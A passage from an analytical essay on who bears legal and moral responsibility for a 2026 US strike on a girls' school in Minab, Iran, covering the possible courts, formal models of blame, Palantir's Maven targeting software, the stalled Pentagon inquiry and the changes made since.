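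Lawyers with no wish to defend the war have criticized the mission's finding. The Opinio Juris post that calls the analysis unconvincing also describes the American and Israeli attack on Iran as an act of aggression and states that both countries undoubtedly committed war crimes. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. According to Rona, the mission found that the attack on the sports center in Lamerd was disproportionate, while several news reports call it indiscriminate. Both terms can be right, because Additional Protocol I treats disproportionate attacks as one kind of indiscriminate attack.

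The published evidence makes the finding of recklessness plausible but does not prove it. The finding depends mainly on whether the people who approved the strike saw the warnings about old records, and the American government has not said whether they did.

After the report came out, the State Department accused the Human Rights Council of anti-American rhetoric and of leniency toward repressive governments. The department was explaining the US withdrawal from the Council, which UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) dates to February 2025. The charge of leniency is hard to reconcile with this report, in which the mission also accused Iran of crimes against humanity. The Council discussed the findings on 21 September, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

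The closest thing to a legal defense is President Trump's remark in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and "mistakes are made" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). If true, this rebuts a charge of intentionally attacking a school but not one of recklessness, since people can take a serious risk without wanting the harm that follows.

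### State responsibility and reparation

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The acts of its armed forces and intelligence agencies count as its own, so a state can be responsible even if nobody identifies a guilty officer.

State responsibility avoids the problem of knowledge scattered across several offices. If one American agency had a note about the school and another approved the target, both were acting for the United States. The government could still defend itself by showing that it had done everything feasible to verify the building, because the law requires only that effort. An outdated record does not prove a breach on its own, but a state will find it harder than an individual planner would to explain why nobody checked it.

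A claim could also rest on the legality of the war. If the attack on Iran was aggression, as the Opinio Juris post argues, the United States would owe reparation for the school even if planners had checked the target perfectly. In 2022 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage linked to its unlawful military intervention there. The United States would dispute that its war on Iran was unlawful.

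A state that commits a breach is legally obliged to make reparation, which should undo the harm as far as possible. A child's death cannot be undone, so reparation takes the form of compensation and satisfaction, the legal term for measures such as acknowledging the breach or formally apologizing.

An *ex gratia* payment, which a government makes without admitting that it broke the law, may give a family as much money as a court award. The government decides whether to offer it and how much. The American payments to the families of the Belgrade victims were *ex gratia*, as was the 1996 settlement over Iran Air Flight 655, in which the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed and Iran dropped its case at the ICJ. Such payments can reach families years before a court award would, but they leave legal responsibility unresolved.

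### Which courts could hear a case

Several courts could in principle deal with the Minab strike, but each faces a serious obstacle.

| Court | What it could decide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US court-martial | Dereliction and other offenses by service members | The military has to bring the charges |
| US federal court | War crimes charges under the War Crimes Act of 1996 | The Justice Department has to prosecute |
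| Iranian court | Crimes committed on Iranian soil | The suspects and most of the evidence are in American hands |
| Court in a third country | War crimes under universal jurisdiction, which some states claim over suspects of any nationality | Many states require the suspect to be present, and senior officials may have immunity |
| ICC | War crimes by individuals | Neither the United States nor Iran is a member |
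| ICJ | Whether the United States broke international law and owes reparation | Washington would have to consent |

In December 2025, Iran was still working on a law to define international crimes and give its courts jurisdiction over them, according to Opinio Juris' *Between Sovereignty and Universality* (2025). Without that law, its courts could probably still try the deaths as ordinary killings, but a judgment against absent Americans would have little practical effect.

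The ICC can sometimes try citizens of countries that never joined it. The Jerusalem Post reports an argument that the court could examine alleged Iranian crimes in Jordan and Cyprus, both members. That argument does not apply to Minab, because the missiles landed in Iran, which is not a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over past events through a special declaration, but this would also expose Iranian officials to investigation for the crackdown on protesters, so Tehran has a strong reason not to make one. The UN Security Council could also refer the case, but the United States has a veto. If a case reached the ICC, its judges would apply Article 30, and the old record would be the defense's best evidence.

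The ICJ would be better suited to an error spread across several agencies, because it judges states. In its case over Flight 655, Iran relied partly on a 1955 friendship treaty with the United States. The United States gave notice in 2018 that it was leaving that treaty, and no other agreement appears to let Iran bring the Minab strike before the court without American consent.

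## Dividing blame among analysts, software makers, commanders and policymakers

A person can deserve blame for a strike even if no court could punish them for it. An agency may have to decide whom to dismiss, and victims' families may want an apology from whoever could have prevented the strike. This kind of blame is hard to divide because many people contributed to the error, and some of them relied on software that others built.

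### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance was no excuse if it came from negligence, and officials could be responsible for a mistake they had not specifically foreseen if they should have expected mistakes of that kind. Thompson rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, since we learn little about any of its members that way.

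Later writers asked whether there could be cases where nobody is responsible for what a machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that changes its own rules through experience may do things that neither could have foreseen, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for those actions.

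In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon attacked people it should have spared, its programmers could say they had warned of the risk, and its commander could say nobody could have predicted the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would make no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

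Neither argument fits an outdated target record very well. People chose to buy the software, connected it to databases they knew were old, and decided how many targets to attack on the first day. Producing a bad target from an old entry is also one of such a system's most predictable failures. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that the problem is the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process", whether or not AI was part of it. Albergotti's sources also blamed humans for the Minab strike.

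This reply is convincing in the Minab case, at least on the published accounts. It would be weaker if a model had picked out the school from images for reasons nobody could reconstruct. Even if some people must be responsible, we still have to work out who they are, so Thompson's problem remains.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that blame for failures of automated systems is often misdirected at the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish called the operator a "moral crumple zone" because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

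A targeteer who has 72 seconds to approve each target could easily end up in this position. The Pentagon officially holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, and the operator is the easiest of them to find. The Soufan Center warned in March that criminal liability becomes ambiguous when people rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. Still, Elish's warning does not excuse operators who had time to check and dismissed a warning about the record, because they had real control.

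### Measuring each person's part

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a way to measure shared responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act alone.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election has responsibility 1, because switching any one of their votes would change the result.

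Now suppose that four people reviewed the invented workshop that had become a clinic, and that any one of them could have stopped the strike by checking properly, but all four failed to do so. Correcting any one failure would have saved the clinic with no other change, so N is 0 and each failure has responsibility 1. The numbers add up to 4 because each measures how decisive a failure was, not its share of a fixed total. The other three failures therefore don't reduce any reviewer's responsibility.

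If the commander ignored lone objectors but gave way to two, each reviewer's responsibility would fall to 1/2, because one other reviewer would have to object before any one reviewer's failure to object became decisive. A command that overrules lone objectors therefore makes its reviewers less responsible, which is a good reason to examine whoever runs it more closely.

Chockler and Halpern also define a measure they call "blame", which, unlike responsibility, takes account of what people knew. A person's degree of blame is their average responsibility across all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose one of ten rifles in a firing squad has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks any of the ten rifles is equally likely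 to have the live bullets, each has blame of 1/10.

Suppose one of the four reviewers approves the workshop as a target without opening a new picture that would have shown the clinic. This reviewer believes that 3 percent of such records are stale and that the other three reviewers together catch 90 percent of the stale ones. Skipping the check is decisive only if the record is stale and the others all miss it, and the reviewer puts the chance of that at 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.003. Responsibility is 1 in that case and 0 in all others, so the reviewer's blame is 0.003.

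### How mutual reliance shrinks blame

If all four reviewers reason this way, none of them opens a new picture. Each has blame of 0.003, for a total of only 0.012, yet all 30 stale records in every 1,000 get through, when each reviewer expected only three. If they trust one another more and believe that the others catch 99 percent of stale records, each one's blame drops to 0.0003, but the danger stays the same.

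In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) describe a related problem in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish anyway, so his own catch seems to make no difference and his blame is close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame. Unlike the fishermen, the reviewers expected others to succeed, but either belief makes a person's own conduct look unimportant.

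Sincere confidence can also remove blame. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which uses the same definitions, notes that a marksman who wrongly thinks he has the live bullet can have blame of 1 and responsibility of 0. Conversely, a reviewer who is certain that a record is right has no blame for the strike, however carelessly they became certain.

Assigning blame fairly therefore means considering what the reviewer should have known. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. But if the medical literature clearly describes the danger, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have known about it and tested the patient, and the blame is high if it is based on what the doctor should have believed.

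The table repeats this for the reviewer. In the second row, the reviewer should have realized that the others were reading the same folder and would miss most of its errors. In the third row, the reviewer should also have noticed a warning that this record was out of date. The figures are invented.

| Beliefs used to judge the reviewer | Chance that the record is stale | Chance that the others miss it | Blame |
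|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer actually believed | 3% | 10% | 0.003 |
| Should have known that the others used the same folder | 3% | 90% | 0.027 |
| Should also have noticed the warning | 20% | 90% | 0.18 |
| What everyone knows after the strike | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The last row is hindsight, which investigators have to resist. Most disputes about a real reviewer will be over the two middle rows. Applying the formula can't resolve them until people agree on what a competent reviewer would have believed.

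Even the lowest figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a habit of careless approvals may deserve much more blame than the tiny amount attached to a single one.

### The cost of acting, and shares for a group

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out people's intentions and alternative actions. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) later added the cost of doing better. It takes how much another act would have lowered the chance of harm and multiplies that by (W − c)/W, where c is the extra cost of that act. A larger W makes cost less of an excuse.

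Suppose a two-hour check would have lowered the chance of hitting the clinic by 0.027. If W is 20 hours, the result is 0.027 × 18/20, or about 0.024. If W is four hours, it is about 0.014. The theory doesn't set W, so people still have to judge how much effort a life deserves.

More usefully, the definition bases a person's blame on whichever of their available alternatives gives the highest blame. A targeteer with no time for a two-hour check may still have had time to write "Imagery from 2012, please hold." If such a message would have worked, being too busy for the full check is a poor excuse.

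Friedenberg and Halpern extend the idea to groups. They ask how much the members could have lowered the risk by coordinating, and how burdensome that would have been. They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount of blame they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

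If we ignore cost and assume that any one of the four reviewers could have removed the 3 percent risk, the first reviewer to join the group contributes the full 0.03 reduction and the others add nothing. Averaged over every order in which they could join, each reviewer's share of the blame is 0.0075. These shares add up to the total, so blame no longer disappears when the reviewers trust one another.

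But suppose the reviewers had no time to check unless the commander gave it to them. Preventing the strike then takes the commander and at least one reviewer. If the five people are added one at a time, adding the commander makes prevention possible in every order except those in which the commander comes first. The commander's share is therefore four-fifths of 0.03, or 0.024, and each of the four reviewers' shares is 0.0015. A person who controls other people's time can thus bear most of the blame without having seen the record.

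### Four tests applied to Minab

These ideas suggest that blame depends on how much control a person had over the outcome, what they knew or should have known, and what they would have had to give up to prevent it. It should also depend on whether preventing it was their job, which the formulas omit. A shopkeeper in Minab knew that the building was a school and could in theory have written to the Pentagon, but nobody would blame the shopkeeper for the strike.

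The table applies the four tests using the published accounts of the Minab strike, several of which rest on anonymous sources.

| Who | Control | Knowledge | Cost of preventing the error | Assigned duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DIA, which kept the record | High, because few others could change an official entry | Should have known that many entries were old | Low for one entry, high for the whole database | Clear |
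| The analyst who reportedly noted the change in 2019 | Low, beyond asking for a correction | Knew about the change, but not about any planned strike | Low | Unclear |
| Palantir | High over how Maven displayed and ranked records, none over the records | Should have known that military data goes out of date | Probably low for showing dates, higher for finding errors | None made public |
| Reviewing staff | High, if superiors would have listened | Reportedly had warnings about Iranian records | About two hours for a check, minutes for a question | Clear |
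| The approving commander | High | Mostly what was in the staff's brief | Low for a fixed building | Clear |
| Leaders who set the pace and staffing | High over the conditions for every target | Should have expected errors of this kind | More analysts or a slower start to the war | Clear for resources, not for single targets |

If the former DIA analyst's account is right, the DIA bears blame as an organization, but an individual analyst responsible for thousands of entries deserves much less blame than the managers who knew that reviews were overdue and accepted it.

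The analyst who noted the change is the easiest person to blame unfairly, because no one else is known to have recorded a correction. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators saw the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. Both are mainly failures by the people who should have received the note. If the rules required a formal change request, the analyst should have sent one. But others apparently looked at the same building and corrected nothing, and punishing the analyst who recorded the change would discourage others from reporting what they notice.

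In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that investigators still didn't know who had failed to verify the data. How much blame the reviewing staff deserve depends heavily on the answer. Anyone who ignored a warning about this record deserves a great deal of blame, but if a superior told them to carry on anyway, much of that blame belongs to the superior.

The case for blaming the commander is fairly strong, even if every brief he read was wrong in the same way. A commander who receives short briefs should know that they leave things out. Although he could not have studied 1,000 buildings, he could have taken a minute to ask how many of the targets relied on intelligence more than five years old, and held back the fixed targets among them until someone had checked them.

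Thompson's point applies to senior leaders even if they never saw the file on Minab, since they could expect errors of this kind if they cut the people who looked for them. Crootof writes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after a 2022 plan. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the defense secretary's orders cut that staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Leaders had good evidence that this work mattered. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, in which experts traced half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

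Those cuts are less clearly linked to this school, since the lost specialists might have missed it too. So senior leaders deserve heavy blame for raising the risk across the whole list and a less certain share for the deaths at Minab. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) also criticizes the Pentagon for giving Maven long-term status in March without requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a requirement could not have saved the school, but its absence affects who is to blame for a second mistake of the same kind.

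### Palantir's defense

According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The claim about the data is reasonable, since Palantir did not write the entry or control the database, and few people would want a private company to rewrite military intelligence.

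Palantir's executives also stress that the military makes the decisions. The head of its British business has said it is up to militaries to decide how they use targeting AI, according to MyJoyOnline. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, denied in a CBS interview that AI was "picking the targets". That is true if picking means making the final choice, but software that ranks the possible targets strongly influences that choice.

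The defense addresses a complaint about the data, but the stronger complaint is about what the software did with it. Whoever designed Maven's screens decided whether an officer saw the date of the evidence. If the military specified those details or switched the warnings off, Palantir bears less of the blame. No public account establishes whether Palantir or the military made those decisions.

The company also promotes its software's speed. Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming ten eight-hour working days, that cuts the work per strike from four hours to about 14 seconds. Sankar was describing planning, not the checks on each record. Still, a company that takes credit for saving time should accept some responsibility for warning its customers that planners may also have used that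 time to notice mistakes.

Palantir has described its own responsibilities more broadly elsewhere. In a letter dated a week after the strike, Palantir (2026) quoted its human rights policy, under which it helps protect rights by working with institutions whose tasks are in tension with those rights. This general policy creates no duty to check target records, but it makes it harder for the company to treat the results of that work as solely the institutions' responsibility.

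After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that check the underlying intelligence for errors. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove earlier negligence, because that would discourage companies from fixing things. The same caution makes sense here, though critics may take the change as an admission. The change does suggest that such functions were technically possible, perhaps before February.

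"Palantir" is also partly shorthand for several software makers. The Soufan Center notes that a 2024 agreement brought other vendors' products into Maven, and Anthropic supplied a language model, so the problem of many hands also applies among the companies that made the software.

### Why a lawsuit would probably fail

Whatever its moral share of the blame, Palantir is unlikely to lose a lawsuit brought by the families in an American court. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs. To be protected, a contractor has to show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government didn't. Palantir might not meet the last condition if it knew that users wrongly expected Maven to catch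 old intelligence and didn't tell the government.

Another ruling, *Koohi v. United States* (1992), is closer to Minab. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system on the warship that shot the plane down. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. Federal law bars suits against the government over wartime combat, and the judges extended that protection to the companies, reasoning that the law imposes no duty of reasonable care toward people the military attacks, even by mistake. There is more dispute over how far the protection covers a contractor that departs from the military's instructions.

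Crootof argues that this leaves taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians to suffer the consequences of defects, and that contractors have a strong incentive to talk up their products. She points out that neither American nor international law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war, and has long proposed a system for compensating them. Such a system would pay families without first establishing who was to blame, and would give the military a financial reason to keep its records up to date.

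### If the maker had promised to flag errors

No published contract or manual shows that Palantir promised before the strike that Maven would flag outdated intelligence. Some military staff reportedly expected it to. If that expectation came from them or their commanders, the mistake is mostly the military's. If it came from Palantir's training or sales staff, the company helped create the false confidence even without a written promise.

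Palantir now does best on the test of assigned duty, but a clear promise would give it such a duty. A promise would also make it more reasonable for reviewers to rely on Maven. If the company had told them that Maven flagged 90 percent of stale records, and they had no reason to doubt it, a reviewer who skipped the check on an unflagged record would have blame of only 0.003, even by the standard of what they should have known. If a working flag would have stopped the strike, Maven's failure to raise one would have a responsibility of 1, and the company would have to explain what it had known about the fault.

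The software maker's share of the blame would depend partly on the wording of its promise. A promise to flag conflicts with recent imagery would not cover a site for which the military had supplied no recent imagery. A flag also would not have helped if staff were going to ignore it, as some reportedly ignored the warnings in the databases. In that case, most of the blame would stay with the staff and whoever let them work that way.

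Legally, a broken promise would mainly help the government, which could bring a claim under its contract. The breach might also weaken the *Boyle* defense, since a product that lacked a required warning would not meet its specifications. The families would still have to overcome *Koohi*. Palantir now stresses civilian protection when it sells its targeting software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The more specific those assurances become, the harder it will be for the company to disclaim responsibility for an error its software was supposed to find.

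## Establishing afterwards what went wrong

The blame that the reviewers, the commander or Palantir deserve for the Minab strike depends on facts that only military records can settle, such as whether anyone saw a warning about the school's entry. Interviews help, but people may not remember one target among 1,000, and they may sincerely remember evidence that was never there, as the airline pilots in the simulator study did.

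### The records an inquiry needs

In the invented example of the workshop that had become a clinic, suppose somebody corrects the entry to "clinic" before an investigator opens the database. The investigator then needs a copy of the entry as it stood on the day of the strike and a history of every change, with names and dates. That history would show that an analyst last reviewed the entry in 2016, two years before the army left, so the review itself was not the mistake.

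The investigator also needs to know what was on the officer's screen. A targeting aid builds its display from several sources, and running it again months later may give a different ranking because the data or software has changed. A language model can summarize the same file differently each time. The system therefore has to save what it displayed, along with the software version and the source of each item.

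A log of the officer's actions could decide a case. Suppose the officer opened the target at 9:14:05, saw a warning a second later that nobody had confirmed the building's function since 2012, and closed the warning and approved the target at 9:14:20. An investigator with that log could argue that the officer knew of the risk and took it. Without the log, the investigator would know only that the officer approved the target. Recorded times can be misleading, since a folder may stay open while its reader is at lunch, or a quick approval may follow an hour's discussion in another room. But someone who approved 50 targets in an hour did not spend two hours checking each one.

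| What an investigator needs | What it could settle | Is the US military publicly known to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The target record as it stood that day | What the planners had to work from | Unclear, because the databases may not keep old versions |
| Its edit history | Who last checked the building's use | Partly, since entries have review dates and only certain accounts can change them |
| What the software displayed | Whether users could see how old the evidence was | Unclear for Maven |
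| Warnings, and how staff responded | Whether anyone knew of the risk | Partly, since the databases reportedly displayed warnings, but they may not have stored the responses |
| Votes and approvals | Who accepted the target | Mostly, since agencies that vet a target must vote or explain why they abstained |
| The time each step took | Whether a real check was possible | Unclear |

Palantir advertises audit logs in its commercial software, so Maven may well keep a detailed history too. If it does, it is unclear how long the military stores that history and whether the Minab investigators obtained it.

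An edit history could also resolve a disagreement between two letters from Congress. Senator Kaine wrote in July that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. The letter published by Senator Schiff's office refers only to later reviews that left the database unchanged. The difference matters because someone who formally confirmed the building as a target is more to blame than someone who looked at the site for another purpose.

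### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces began strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was a few meters away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, told Airwars that the family needed two days to gather his remains.

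Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find that night's targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. According to Airwars, no American official had publicly said this about particular strikes before.

The Pentagon sent the family a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. The letter did not state how al-Rawi had died or whether anyone would be held accountable. That summer the Pentagon quietly released a review that acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, and Airwars identified him as al-Rawi. His brother says the family received no American payment.

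Airwars and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there had been a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

The two apparently contradictory answers could both be accurate if the investigators never asked about AI, or if their records omitted it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessors have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. If nobody records the use of AI, finding no sign of it is very weak evidence that it was not used. Airwars is therefore right to say only that al-Rawi "appeared" to be the first civilian whom the US military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

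Nothing public suggests that an old record contributed to his death. But the same gap would hamper an inquiry into a strike that did rely on one, and it prevents the military from learning whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. Suppose AI helped with half of 2,000 strikes, and 15 of the 2,000 hit the wrong place. The AI-assisted strikes might account for five of those errors or for ten. Unless somebody recorded which strikes used AI, supporters and critics of the software can both cite the same total.

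In 2025, after al-Rawi's death, Vice Admiral Whitworth said the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The notice is part of a remedy, but to connect it to a strike, staff would have to copy it, or the product's reference number, into the target folder and then into the record of the attack. The notice also covers only one agency's products and may not cover the rankings that Maven generates.

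### The Minab inquiry

CENTCOM reached a first view within days. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said he was "willing to live with" the final report (Al-Monitor, 2026). Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general and promised to share the result "when we have it" (FOX 5 DC, *Iran girls school bombing*).

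Since then, officials and reporters have disagreed about whether the inquiry is finished:

- In April the general, who came from outside CENTCOM and whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted findings to CENTCOM, according to CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.
- On 19 May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)).
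- In June an Associated Press story carried by WOKV said that the Pentagon was believed to have completed it in May. A source quoted in *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized* also said CENTCOM had finished, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation.
- On 13 July a Pentagon official told Reuters that the investigation was "ongoing".
- On 15 October Bloomberg reported that the report had been all but finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

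The election has passed, and as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published anything.

Most of these statements can be reconciled if the general finished collecting evidence in April and senior officials have been reviewing the result ever since. One official told Cohen that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Some delay is reasonable, since an inquiry limited to the last days before the strike would miss the years of neglect in the database, but this is a poor reason to hold back a nearly complete report. If Bloomberg's account of the plan is right, the timing depended on an election rather than the evidence.

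At the hearing on 19 May, Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted initial responsibility for earlier mistaken strikes before its investigations ended, according to Al-Monitor. Cooper replied that this case was "more complex than the average strike" and that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. The satellite pictures contradict his claim about the location, as a wall had separated the school from the base for almost ten years. Smith's argument is strong even if the case is complex, because the government could admit that its missiles hit the school before establishing who failed to check the record.

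### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

After a strike, the military assesses the damage in up to three stages. In the first two, analysts establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. They completed both for Minab within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said in July that nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab, and that they knew of no precedent for omitting it after such a prominent strike.

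A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be separate from agencies that might have had a role in the strike. The DIA kept the faulty record, so it should not judge its own work. But one of Cohen's sources pointed out that the DIA could have supplied its analysis as evidence without deciding who was at fault. The investigating general could have weighed it like a statement from any other witness with an interest in the outcome.

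The same source suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program, and the agency's director later lost his job. The source said senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat. This is one anonymous person's reading of their motives, but the dismissal would have given any officer reason to hesitate before ordering another review.

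CENTCOM also restricted access to the interviews with service members involved in the strike to a handful of officers, Cohen's sources said, while commanders were still attacking targets in Iran. Secrecy can protect witnesses and any later prosecution. But if the interviews revealed that staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence, other targeting teams needed to know that immediately. The US Air Force handles a similar conflict after plane crashes by running two inquiries. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality to help prevent the next crash, and a separate accident board writes a public report. CENTCOM could have sent its targeting staff a short warning about old records, without names, while the investigation continued.

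### What Congress has asked for

In March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI had played in selecting targets, and whether and when people reviewed its output, according to Asia Times. In a July letter to Hegseth and Cooper, 25 senators demanded the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar errors, and a briefing, all by 20 July. On 24 July Senator Kaine sent seven questions to be answered by 14 August, including how analysts can report doubts about a target, what happens after they do, and who still had to sign off on the report.

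Kaine's questions about procedure are among the easiest to answer in public, because the answers do not have to reveal intelligence about Iran. But neither he nor the 25 senators specifically asked for Maven's logs or the edit history of the school's entry. If the investigators did not collect those records, lawmakers could receive the full report and still not know what staff had seen.

Members of Congress have also tried to use the annual defense bill to get information about the Minab investigation. In June, senators added a provision to their draft that would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the investigation and other material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). The House committee's version would require reporting on the inquiry, according to a summary by the House Armed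 Services Committee Democrats. Neither provision binds the Pentagon unless it becomes law.

Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Defense One lists investigations among the possible consequences. Until now, the lawmakers pressing hardest have been in the minority and have mostly been limited to writing letters. As committee chairs, they could subpoena the report and the logs behind it, although the administration could resist in court or supply them only in classified form.

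### What the Pentagon could publish

Officials have said much more about why the inquiry is taking so long than about which parts of it need to stay secret. Some parts probably do, because a satellite image can reveal how much detail American satellites capture, and a report on a commander's whereabouts may expose the person who supplied it. Junior staff could face threats if their names became public. An enemy that learned which changes to a building trigger a warning could disguise a barracks better.

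These are reasons to remove particular passages. The Pentagon could publish the date of the newest picture the planners used without the picture itself. It could disclose whether a warning appeared on the school's own entry, which office dismissed it, and how long the review took. It could also explain whether Maven identified the building from imagery or passed on the old entry. Iran would learn little of military value from this, since the location of the school, the type of missile and the poor state of the records are already public.

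Such openness has precedents. Less than three months after the Belgrade bombing, Tenet publicly described how one officer had got the target's location wrong and how another's warning had failed to prevent the bombing, without naming either man. In April 2016, under seven months after the Kunduz attack, the military released a redacted report detailed enough to follow the crew's decisions almost minute by minute. By early December, more than nine months had passed since the Minab strike.

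The Pentagon could also acknowledge the deaths in its annual report on civilian casualties, as it did with al-Rawi's. In August, however, an official told NBC that even the 2025 report would come only "in the coming months", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Accused of Jaw-Dropping War Cover-Up*. The deaths at the school belong in the 2026 report, and the entry on al-Rawi's case suggests that theirs could be very short. An unclassified version of the investigation would be far more useful, provided that lawmakers could also read the full text and check that officials had not removed passages merely to avoid embarrassment.

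## Changes made since Minab and the errors they would catch

The Pentagon has not yet published its inquiry into Minab, but CENTCOM has already changed how it checks targets. The fullest public account is a second-hand report in The Yeshiva World on 22 September 2026, apparently based on Bloomberg's reporting. By then CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. CENTCOM also added more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and websites, and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets.

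These changes fit what went wrong at Minab, where a program looking for conflicts with the old entry would have found many. But nobody has published how often the new functions catch a stale record or how many false alarms they raise. It is also unclear whether they run on every target or only when an analyst asks. This matters because, before the strike, reviewers reportedly asked for an image comparison only if something already looked odd.

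Admiral Cooper's May memo on protecting civilians was not a new procedure. A CENTCOM spokesman described it to Breaking Defense as a "general reminder to the force".

### Why Maven can't correct the record

Pentagon officials stress that Maven cannot select or remove targets by itself, or correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases. Suppose Maven now flags the hypothetical repair shop that became a clinic, and an officer removes it from the target list. The official entry still reads "vehicle repair", so the clinic stays off the no-strike list, and the next planner who searches for repair shops will find it again.

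The limit makes sense because an enemy could put a false school on a public map, and a program that could rewrite records might then erase a real barracks. But if the entry is left alone, staff have to catch the same error every time. If they wrongly dismiss 5 percent of flags and the workshop comes up on ten separate lists, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

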